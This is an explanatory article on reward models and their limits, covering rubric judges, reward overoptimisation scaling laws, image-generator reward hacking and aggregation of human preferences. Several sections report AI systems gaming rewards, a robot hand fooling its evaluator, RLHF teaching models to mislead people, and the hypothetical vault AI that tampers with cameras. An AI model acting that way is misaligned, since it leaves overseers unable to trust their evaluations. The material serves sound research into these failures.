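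The AI judge also missed features that a program could count. Before training, sentences in the model's stories averaged 13 words, compared with 17 in the human originals. After training on the rubrics, they averaged 27. Li and colleagues added a second reward from a program that compared features such as sentence length, paragraphs and punctuation with the human text. The average fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. A program can check countable features like these, and the AI judge can be used for the rest.

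### Readable criteria and the judge's own taste

The people whose judgement a rubric is meant to express can read it and object to it. Because the criteria were in words, Meta's researchers could see that their first rubrics penalised deliberate omissions. A newspaper's editors could delete the criterion about how high the water rose, or argue over whether vividness should count for more than 0.3. If they had trained a reward model instead, they would have to infer from its scores what it was rewarding, then collect more comparisons and hope that training corrected the model.

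But the result still depends on how the judge interprets "vivid". Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply the same rubrics to the same reports by AI research systems. One judge gave OpenAI's system 62 percent of the available marks, and the other gave it 77 percent. They disagreed on about 28 percent of the criteria that called for critical analysis and about 15 percent of those that asked for lists or depth. The choice of judge also affected the scores for Meta's stories. With the new rubrics, stronger judges scored the human stories higher, while Qwen3.5-27B scored the AI stories higher.

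A judge can also make different kinds of mistakes on different criteria. In another test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash marked 100 invented chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87 percent of the time, but only 38 to 58 percent of the time for qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness. Factual accuracy was a yes-or-no question and the other qualities had several levels, so the gap doesn't show that it judged facts more reliably. On the qualities with several levels, most of its misses were by one level, and on average it was too generous. It also recognised only 14 percent of the replies that were too long.

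Their toolkit has the judge assess each criterion separately, so that a good impression on one doesn't affect the others, and shuffles the order of the options. It can also combine several judges and let a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. These measures reduce errors in applying the rubric, but they don't specify what the editors mean by "vivid".

Marked examples can supply some of that meaning. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five marked examples for grading chemistry exams, its accuracy rose from 78.0 to 80.7 percent. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on the human graders' marks reached 86.8 percent. The graders' marks apparently contained information about their standard that the written criteria and a few examples didn't convey.

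The newspaper could therefore have its editors mark a sample of captions on every criterion and compare their marks with the judge's. If the marks agree on names and dates but not on vividness, the judge can check the facts, while the editors, or a reward model trained on their choices, can decide which captions are vivid.

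## What happens when a system optimises an incomplete objective hard?

A caption rubric or a reward model may match the judgements of a newspaper's editors on nearly every caption they have marked, yet still overrate the captions a system produces to raise its score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its objective but fails at what its designers wanted, and overoptimisation when raising the score further makes the real result worse.

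### What an omission costs

Suppose the newspaper divides 10 units of effort between photographs, $a$, and captions, $b$. The true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, so each extra unit of effort on either one adds less than the one before. The proxy includes only $\sqrt{a}$.

| Effort on photographs | Effort on captions | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
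| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Raising the proxy increases the true value at first, because the photographs have had too little effort. Past the even split, it lowers the true value. Moving from there to all photographs raises the proxy from 2.24 to 3.16 but lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16. The proxy measures photographs accurately, but the true value falls because the proxy leaves out captions, which compete for the same effort.

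Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. A constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, represents limited resources. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so the attributes can't all keep increasing. A robot optimises a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, changing the world within the constraint until the proxy is as high as possible.

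The result requires two conditions. First, for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with a utility of at least $u$ must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below $u$, however low $u$ is and whichever algorithm the robot uses. If the compactness condition fails, a robot can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

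The square-root example limits the damage because effort can't drop below zero. Readers' trust can become negative when it turns into distrust. Let $b$ now stand for trust, and let the true value be $(1-e^{-a})+(1-e^{-b})$, still with $a+b=10$. The even split has a true value of 1.99. Moving from there to $a=12$ and $b=-2$ raises the proxy, $1-e^{-a}$, by less than 0.01, while the true value falls to −5.39. At $a=15$ and $b=-5$, the true value is −146.

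Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being, but can put only two of these into the proxy. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

One remedy in the model is to keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed, and it rules out useful trades. If the newspaper has to keep 9 units of effort on captions, it can't move any to its neglected photographs.

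Another remedy is for a person to keep changing the proxy so that it covers the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. When photographs get 1 unit of effort and captions 9, a little more effort on photographs adds three times as much value as the same effort on captions. An editor could therefore have the system improve photographs, then stop it when the two get equal effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this supervision brings steady improvement if the system works slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't waste resources. The system must also leave the person able to change its objective.

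### Loopholes and capable systems

Omissions also cause systems to satisfy the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, a behaviour described in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which put that face on top without any stacking.

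The reward did not require the block to stay upright or to sit directly above the blue one. Both requirements are easy to state once somebody has seen the flipped block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weaker learning algorithm might never find such a loophole, so a specification that works with one system can fail with a better one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take this argument to its extreme in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how a system brings them about. In their model, danger comes from competence. A robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while an extremely capable robot pursuing an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world into something people would find worthless. They give conditions under which making a fixed objective of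 this kind safe would require an impractical amount of information from the designer. They also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

The proof assumes that the system finds the best way to raise a fixed proxy. Training may produce systems that pursue something else, as Turner argues, and designers can revise an objective when they see it going wrong. The result is more useful as a reason to keep objectives open to revision than as a forecast about any particular system.

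### How far to optimise a learned reward

A reward model also leaves things out, but there is no list of what is missing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences with language models from the GPT-3 family in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every output would have cost too much. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them to predict its choices.

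The researchers then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. One method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method moved the answers from the starting model's by $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the quantity that the drift penalty in RLHF uses. The true reward, according to the large model, followed these curves:

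$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rise slows and reverses as drift grows. Each method has its own values. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which means keeping the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero when $d$ is 4. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that drift. The predicted reward keeps rising throughout, so the developer can't detect the decline from that score.

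Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing.

Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with an average of zero. An answer with a predicted reward of $\hat{x}$ then has an expected true reward of

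$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ the noise. If the two vary equally, an answer that scores 4 is really worth 2 on average. That is disappointing, but still better than the 1.5 to expect from an answer that scores 3. Noise of this kind shrinks the gains without reversing them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

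*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on drift (the square of Gao's $d$), the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

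$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Training is modelled here as a search for the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is typically about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and provides no information about the quality of any others, so it can't support a gain much larger than that of the best of those answers. A separate argument shows that a system that may drift by at most $K$ can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations.

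By this rule, the benefit of more data grows slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles $\log M$, which multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4 and justifies about twice as much drift.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. For their smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best true reward and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent. This result barely distinguishes the two, though the square root fit better for larger reward models. Both fit far better than formulas in which the gain grows with $M$ or its square root. The researchers chose or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a new one.

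### Five million votes on images

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Most of the team works at Arena, the company that collected the votes through its public leaderboard, where people choose between images from unnamed models. The team then used the reward model to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, with reinforcement learning.

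When the votes were the only reward, the score kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. Even at its best, the trained model won only 50.7 percent of comparisons with the original, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which saw each pair in both orders. The images stayed about as attractive or became more so, but they increasingly left out things the user had asked for. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the single score. A voter's choice reflects both how an image looks and whether it matches the request, so better looks can make up for a missing object.

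They therefore added a rubric for faithfulness. A language model turned each of 10,000 requests into yes-or-no questions, about 18 per request, and a vision-language model answered them for each image. The reward was the share of questions answered "yes". Questions can depend on one another, so an image with no skulls also fails the question about whether the skulls are tiny.

This led the generator to add unrequested objects that made the requested things easier to recognise. When asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A second rubric penalised such additions, but applying it to every request stripped out harmless background detail. Ban and colleagues therefore added a gate that turns the rubric on only when a request is strict. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while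 "Cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention. The language model that sorted the requests matched human labels 89.5 percent of the time.

The researchers then looked through 205 cases in which the trained model had lost to the original. They found two recurring faults, garbled text and a drift towards photographic realism when the user had asked for another style. They built a detector for each and used the detectors as a veto on the reward from votes. Let $z$ be the vote-based reward for an image, in standard deviations above or below the average, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 if not. The reward after the veto is

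$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If an image has garbled text, a vote-based reward of 1.5 drops to 0, but a reward of −0.5 stays the same. Images without faults get no bonus, because a bonus would let the generator raise its reward simply by making images that pass the detectors. The full reward adds $\bar{z}$ to the scores from the two rubrics, with equal weights.

| Reward used in training | Wins against the original model (%) |
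|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7 |
| Faithfulness rubric only | 36.6 |
| Votes and faithfulness | 58.9 |
| The same, plus the rubric on additions for all requests | 60.5 |
| The same, but with that rubric for strict requests only | 64.2 |
| The same, plus detectors that give a bonus | 52.6 |
| The same detectors, used as a veto | 63.5 |
| Average of the models that scored 64.2 and 63.5 | 66.0 |

The table strongly supports combining votes with a faithfulness rubric and using the gate. It also shows that a veto worked much better than a bonus, but the model with the veto did no better overall than the one with no detectors. The veto led to more wins for faithfulness and clean text and fewer for composition. Averaging the two models' learned changes combined some of the strengths of both.

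People voting on the leaderboard confirmed the overall gain, rating the original model at 1,133 and the final one at 1,202. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means the final model would win about 60 percent of direct comparisons with the original. The version without detectors had already reached 1,190, and the remaining 12 points are within the margin of error, so most of the gain came from the votes, the rubrics and the gate. Nobody put the votes-only model on the leaderboard, so the evidence that it got worse comes from AI judges. Each setting was also trained only once.

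The method also worked on a second generator, Ideogram 4, with an extra reward for rendering text correctly. The version trained on votes without the rubrics won only 26.6 percent of comparisons with the original model, while the version trained on votes and both rubrics won 55.3 percent.

Ban and colleagues also varied the number of votes used to train the reward model while keeping the rubrics. The trained generator won 53.7 percent of comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7 percent with 100,000, 61.1 percent with 500,000 and 64.2 percent with all of them. Aouad and colleagues would predict this slow growth, and adding millions of votes helped less than the rubrics did.

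### What image rewards overlook

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a smaller generator, Janus-Pro, separately on several existing rewards. Training on a reward model of human preferences led to oversaturated colours and less accurate content. Training on an object detector led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Training on each reward raised its score but lowered others, and combining the two rewards helped only partly.

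All the rewards also produced the same kind of fault, such as warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. Hong and colleagues tested eight existing measures on 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible fault. The best measure gave the image without the fault a higher score about 68 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. Adding more rewards of these kinds would not have helped much, since none reliably detected the fault.

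The researchers built a reward for this one fault by using about 200 example images to find the best wording of a question to a vision-language model. The reward scored the image without the fault higher 80 percent of the time. When they added it to the preference reward, the generator's realism score on a standard test rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its aesthetics score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Unlike in Ban's experiment, a reward for avoiding a fault improved the overall result. The two studies used different generators and detectors, so comparing them doesn't show when a bonus is safe. Ban's result is a reason to test a veto as well.

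Training a reward model on human preferences can itself make the model worse at recognising what an image contains. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined HPSv3, a vision-language model trained on more than a million human preferences. The training raised the model's accuracy on one set of human preferences from 56.6 to 66.8 percent, but lowered its accuracy on questions about objects, positions and numbers from 89.4 to 76.5 percent. Two images for the same request usually differ in looks as well as content, so a model can predict many preferences from looks alone.

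*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this effect. When asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, a generator trained on HPSv3 added a person nobody had requested, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

Su's team trained the reward model on a mix of ordinary votes and pairs in which one image had two descriptions, only one of them correct. Because the image is the same in both cases, the reward model can't identify the correct description from how good the image looks. Generators trained on the new reward model did better on requests with several objects and positions than those trained on HPSv3, which had learned from six times as many human preferences.

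### Outputs that fool the judge

So far, the true standard has been a person's judgement, or a large model in its place. But people can also be wrong about what they see. The researchers who taught a simulated robot to do backflips from human comparisons in 2017 also trained a simulated hand to grasp a ball. Krakovna and colleagues describe how the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to the evaluator to be holding the ball. The evaluator's choices rewarded the appearance of a grasp, and a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would have done the same.

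Language models can learn to mislead people through ordinary training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's answers with known correct labels, before and after RLHF. Training made the models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, although nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone or designed a reward to encourage it. Asking whether people prefer the trained model's answers is therefore an unreliable test of success.

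Gao's experiments treated the large reward model's verdicts as the truth, so they measured the gap between a learned reward and the judge's verdicts. They could not detect the additional gap between those verdicts and what the judge would want with full information.

*What You See Isn’t Always What You Want*, an essay on an AI alignment forum, argues that even an ideal judge can't reliably reward the intended behaviour if they see only one camera image at a time, because different situations can produce the same image. A robot rewarded for seeing blue may gather blue blocks, as its designer intended, but if it also has blue paint, it can get the same view by painting. Whether the reward works therefore depends on what the robot can do as well as on how well the judge rates images. Judging longer sequences of images makes the problem easier, because the judge may then see the painting happen.

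*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops the argument with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system considers many plans for operating the vault and predicts what the camera would show after each one. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. If the plans are too complicated for people to follow, they can't tell which kind they have approved.

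More cameras would be harder to fool, and the essay recommends adding them as a precaution. But each new camera rules out only the plans that fail to fool it, and a more capable system can search through more plans. The vault is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of how often such plans would arise. The simulated hand shows that the basic failure can occur without an advanced system or an intention to deceive.

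### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Limiting drift from the starting model is the most common precaution, and it works mainly as a way of stopping early. In Gao's experiments, a drift penalty kept the model from drifting as far but didn't improve the true reward at any given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still help a developer who would otherwise train past the peak in true reward, but it can't correct the reward model's errors. The rule from Aouad and colleagues suggests how fast to raise the limit as data grows. To find the peak, a developer needs some judgements that the reward model wasn't trained on.

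Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because people judge the kinds of output the system has begun to produce. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total drift into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true reward, but they did not test this prediction. The evidence for fresh labels comes from actual training. For example, Pong systems sometimes played endless rallies when all their comparisons were collected at the start of training, and Ban's team could write detectors for garbled text only because they looked at what their trained model was doing. New labels don't help if the judge makes the same mistake again.

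Cautious estimates lower the reward for outputs whose scores are uncertain. One way to produce them is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. If three models score one photograph 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and another 0.5, 4.8 and 5.0, the first gets the higher reward, although the second has the higher average. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a cautious estimate can succeed where an ordinary one fails, and experiments in which groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. As with choosing what to ask people, using several models helps little if they share a mistake, such as failing to penalise warped tennis rackets.

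The evidence for using a veto rather than a bonus is good but comes only from Ban's study, and a veto covers only faults that somebody has already found. Rubrics and the paired descriptions from Su's team also need a person to notice what is missing, but one correction can apply to many requests. Adding a faithfulness rubric to the votes has some of the clearest support of all the changes tested on image generators, because it improved results for both generators in Ban's study.

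Help for evaluators is the only one of these remedies aimed at outputs that fool people, but it has the least evidence. A newspaper could show its editors the frames taken before and after a photograph, which might reveal that the photographer staged it. For the vault, Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose asking the AI system whether the diamond is still there. A system that predicts what a tampered camera will show must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen.

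Training it to answer truthfully is difficult because people can supply correct answers only for simple cases they understand. A system that reports what it has worked out will match all of those answers, but so will one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, and nobody has reliable answers to train on for those cases.

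## Is there one objective behind the judgement at all?

The remedies for overoptimisation assume that the proxy approximates a true value. But some judgements may have no single true value behind them, because the judge can't rank the options or because several judges rank them differently. In those cases, collecting more comparisons won't make a reward model more accurate, because there is no single value for it to estimate.

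### What one number requires

For a score to represent an editor's preferences between photographs, the editor must be able to say which of any two is better, or that they are equally good. The preferences must not be circular, because A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Trade-offs, such as how much drama makes up for a blurred face, must also not depend on which other photographs are being considered.

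Reinforcement learning requires more, because it adds up rewards over time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. A suitable reward exists exactly when those preferences meet five conditions:

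- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
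- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

The first four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The fifth makes it possible to split the value of a history into separate rewards. Let $t$ be one step (what the system observes and does), $h$ the history that follows it, and $u$ the value of a history. Then

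$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The value of the whole history is the reward for its first step plus the discount $\gamma(t)$, a number between 0 and 1, times the value of the rest.

A simple wish can break the fifth condition. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe a task with two states in which a system should take a different action in each, in either order. Suppose a newspaper wants one portrait picture and one landscape picture over a weekend and doesn't mind which comes first. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, which here are the day and the shape of the picture. Let $p_1$ and $l_1$ be the rewards for a portrait and a landscape on Saturday, and $p_2$ and $l_2$ the rewards on Sunday. Then

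$$(p_1 + l_2) + (l_1 + p_2) = (p_1 + p_2) + (l_1 + l_2)$$

The left side is the total score of the two good weekends, and the right side is the total for the two bad ones. Since the totals are equal, the good weekends can't both score higher than both bad ones, whatever the four rewards are. That would require Saturday's picture to reverse the preference between Sunday's pictures, but a discount can only shrink that preference.

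The solution is to include Saturday's picture in Sunday's state. A single number can then express the task, with a reward of 1 for a change of shape. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or determines that none exists. Sometimes a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

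A limit on an average causes a deeper problem, because it breaks independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest average profit, provided that passengers arrive no more than 5 minutes late on average. Plan A earns £10 a trip and is 5 minutes late, while plan B earns £14 and is 8 minutes late, so the firm has to choose A. Now suppose half of its trips use plan C, which earns £6 and is 2 minutes late. If the other half use A, the firm averages £8 a trip and 3.5 minutes late. If they use B, it averages £10 and 5 minutes late, so it now prefers B. No fixed score per trip can produce both choices, because adding C to each side can't change which total is higher. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example. The firm can still state its goal exactly, as a quantity to maximise and a limit to respect.

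### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that completeness fails even for some small everyday choices. Her example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, purely on taste, by someone who has tried both. Suppose the person finds that neither tastes better. If the two tasted equally good, a small improvement to the pie, such as whipped cream, should make it the better choice. But the person may still find that neither is better, which means the plain pie and the sorbet were not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, applies her argument to AI.

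If someone judges that neither the pie nor the sorbet is better, and that adding cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it better than the sorbet, no score can reproduce those judgements. The pie and the sorbet must have the same score, so the pie with cream must score higher than the sorbet.

Chang chose taste as the example to rule out the possibility that the person doesn't know which dessert they prefer, since the person is the authority on their own taste and has tried both. That is fairly convincing for desserts but less so for front pages, where an editor may also be unsure how readers will react.

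A reward model would rank two options even when a person's choices show no preference between them. Suppose an editor prefers a sharper copy of a portrait to a softer copy 95 percent of the time, but picks each copy over a flood picture only half the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts that the sharper portrait beats the flood picture 66 percent of the time, and that the flood picture beats the softer portrait equally often. A system trained to maximise the score would choose the sharper portrait every time.

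However, these choices don't prove that the pictures are on a par. An editor whose liking for portraits changes from day to day would make the same choices while having a definite preference each time.

The system still has to choose a picture for the front page, but it can do so without treating one as better. It could score drama and intimacy separately, and rank one photograph above another only if it is better on one and at least as good on the other. If the softer portrait scores 2 for drama and 8 for intimacy, the sharper one 3 and 9, and the flood 9 and 2, then the sharper portrait ranks above the softer one, and neither portrait ranks above or below the flood. An editor or a coin toss can then decide between the sharper portrait and the flood. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends separate scores of this kind, among other ways to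 represent such gaps in a ranking, and cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

Goodman goes further, arguing that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. On Chang's account, a person resolves a hard choice by committing to an option, and the commitment itself gives them a reason to choose it. Goodman's argument seems too strict for choosing a front page, where a coin toss would do little harm. It is more persuasive for someone choosing a career, or for a public body choosing between rival definitions of fairness, which is Goodman's main example.

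### Consistent judges and inconsistent majorities

A group may lack a single ranking even if all its members have one. Suppose three editors rank three photographs.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | Flood | Portrait | Football |
| Editor 2 | Portrait | Football | Flood |
| Editor 3 | Football | Flood | Portrait |

Two of the three prefer the flood to the portrait, two prefer the portrait to the football, and two prefer the football to the flood. If they vote on the flood and the portrait first, the flood wins and then loses to the football. If they start with the portrait and the football, the portrait wins and then loses to the flood. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide which photograph goes on the front page. A reward model would give all three photographs the same score, which would hide the cycle.

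Even without a cycle, pooling can produce a result that most judges would reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF on many people's pooled comparisons is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose three editors rank the flood picture first, the portrait second and the football last, while two others rank the portrait first, the football second and the flood last. The portrait wins with 7 points to the flood's 6 and the football's 2, although three of the five editors prefer the flood to the portrait. Without the football, the flood would have won by three votes to two. A developer who pools comparisons has therefore adopted a particular voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

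Adding up how strongly people feel would avoid cycles. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities under certain conditions. The individuals and the group must all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, everyone must have the same beliefs about what is likely, and the group must follow any preference that all its members share. In symbols,

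$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, but that requires a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, which their choices between photographs don't provide.

Pooling judgements can also hide the views of people who notice more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a system trained on their judgements will probably do harm.

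### Matching a system to one medic

Tests of judgement can leave out disputed cases, as *TASTE* did by keeping only comparisons about which a researcher felt strongly. But a medic with two casualties has to decide whom to treat first, even when the choice is disputed. In interviews reported in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians gave different criteria for this decision, called triage, and several said that some of it goes beyond official checklists.

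In 2022 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced In the Moment, a research programme on decisions where trusted experts disagree and there is no agreed right answer. The programme began with battlefield triage. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) compares the problem to outlining an organ on a medical scan. Radiologists draw different outlines, so researchers check whether a program's outline falls within the range of theirs.

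*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team in the programme measured medics' priorities. The team gave each medic short scenarios designed to test one attribute at a time, such as how much they prioritise saving the most lives. A medic who gives this high priority might treat several moderately injured people before one severely injured person. Another attribute was how much weight the medic gave to a patient's quality of life after treatment.

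The team represented each attribute by a distribution, because people don't apply a priority equally strongly in every case. They estimated the distribution from a few answers by spreading each answer over nearby values and adding up the results. They then measured how much it differed from the distribution for an AI system's decisions. In an earlier test with a single number for each person, even systems built to match a particular person typically scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. The team estimated that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50 scenarios, but used fewer.

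One way to match a system to a profile is to describe the desired priorities in a language model's prompt. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unadjusted model treats the thief first, but a model prompted to give weight to moral desert treats the other person first. Another system retrieves past decisions made in similar cases by someone with similar priorities. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes a system in which a language model scores each option on the attributes and a separate statistical model makes the recommendation, which lets people inspect the scores behind a decision.

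Early tests of whether matching increases trust gave mixed results. Participants saw a decision-maker's choices without knowing whether it was a person or an AI system, and rated how much they trusted it. In a trial with 32 medics and other emergency staff, Cohn and colleagues found no significant relationship between matching and trust. In their next study, closer matching was associated with more trust for the attribute about saving lives, but not for the one about quality of life. A relationship appeared for both after the team recalculated the profiles using answers from a larger group. This is weaker evidence than a fresh trial would be because the team developed the new scoring after seeing the first results, though the new scoring may well be better.

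The programme's evaluation team reports clearer results from 64 military medical staff in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues). The team measured four attributes: how much a person considers patients' blame for the situation, favours their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. Participants tended to trust a system more when it matched them more closely on these attributes, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between a matched system and an unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. The two results are compatible, partly because some people give higher trust ratings than others, and a direct choice removes that difference.

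British researchers ran a similar trial in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the March 2026 announcement from the UK defence laboratory Dstl, gives no results.

In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024), the programme's manager, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions. That willingness is a proxy for whether delegation is wise. A medic who favours their own unit may trust a system that does the same, but neither the trust nor the shared preference shows that patients will do better. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that delegation should also depend on how accurate the system's beliefs are and what actions are available to it. According to Kitware, the goal of the programme's second phase, on cybersecurity, is to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60 to 85 percent.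 Reaching that target would be a success only if the systems also made good decisions.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Kidney exchanges match patients who have willing but incompatible donors, so that each patient can receive a kidney from somebody else's donor. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) tests a way of giving some patients priority. People chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, a statistical model turned their pooled choices into a score for each type of patient, and the matching program used the scores as weights. The paper advises against using these particular weights in a real exchange, partly because the survey gave each characteristic, such as age, only two possible values. It also calls for patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to be involved in any real use.

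*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) reports that the pooled scores hid a lot of disagreement. Some participants preferred patients of the second-ranked type to those of the first, and preferences would probably have varied even more in a sample representative of the US population.

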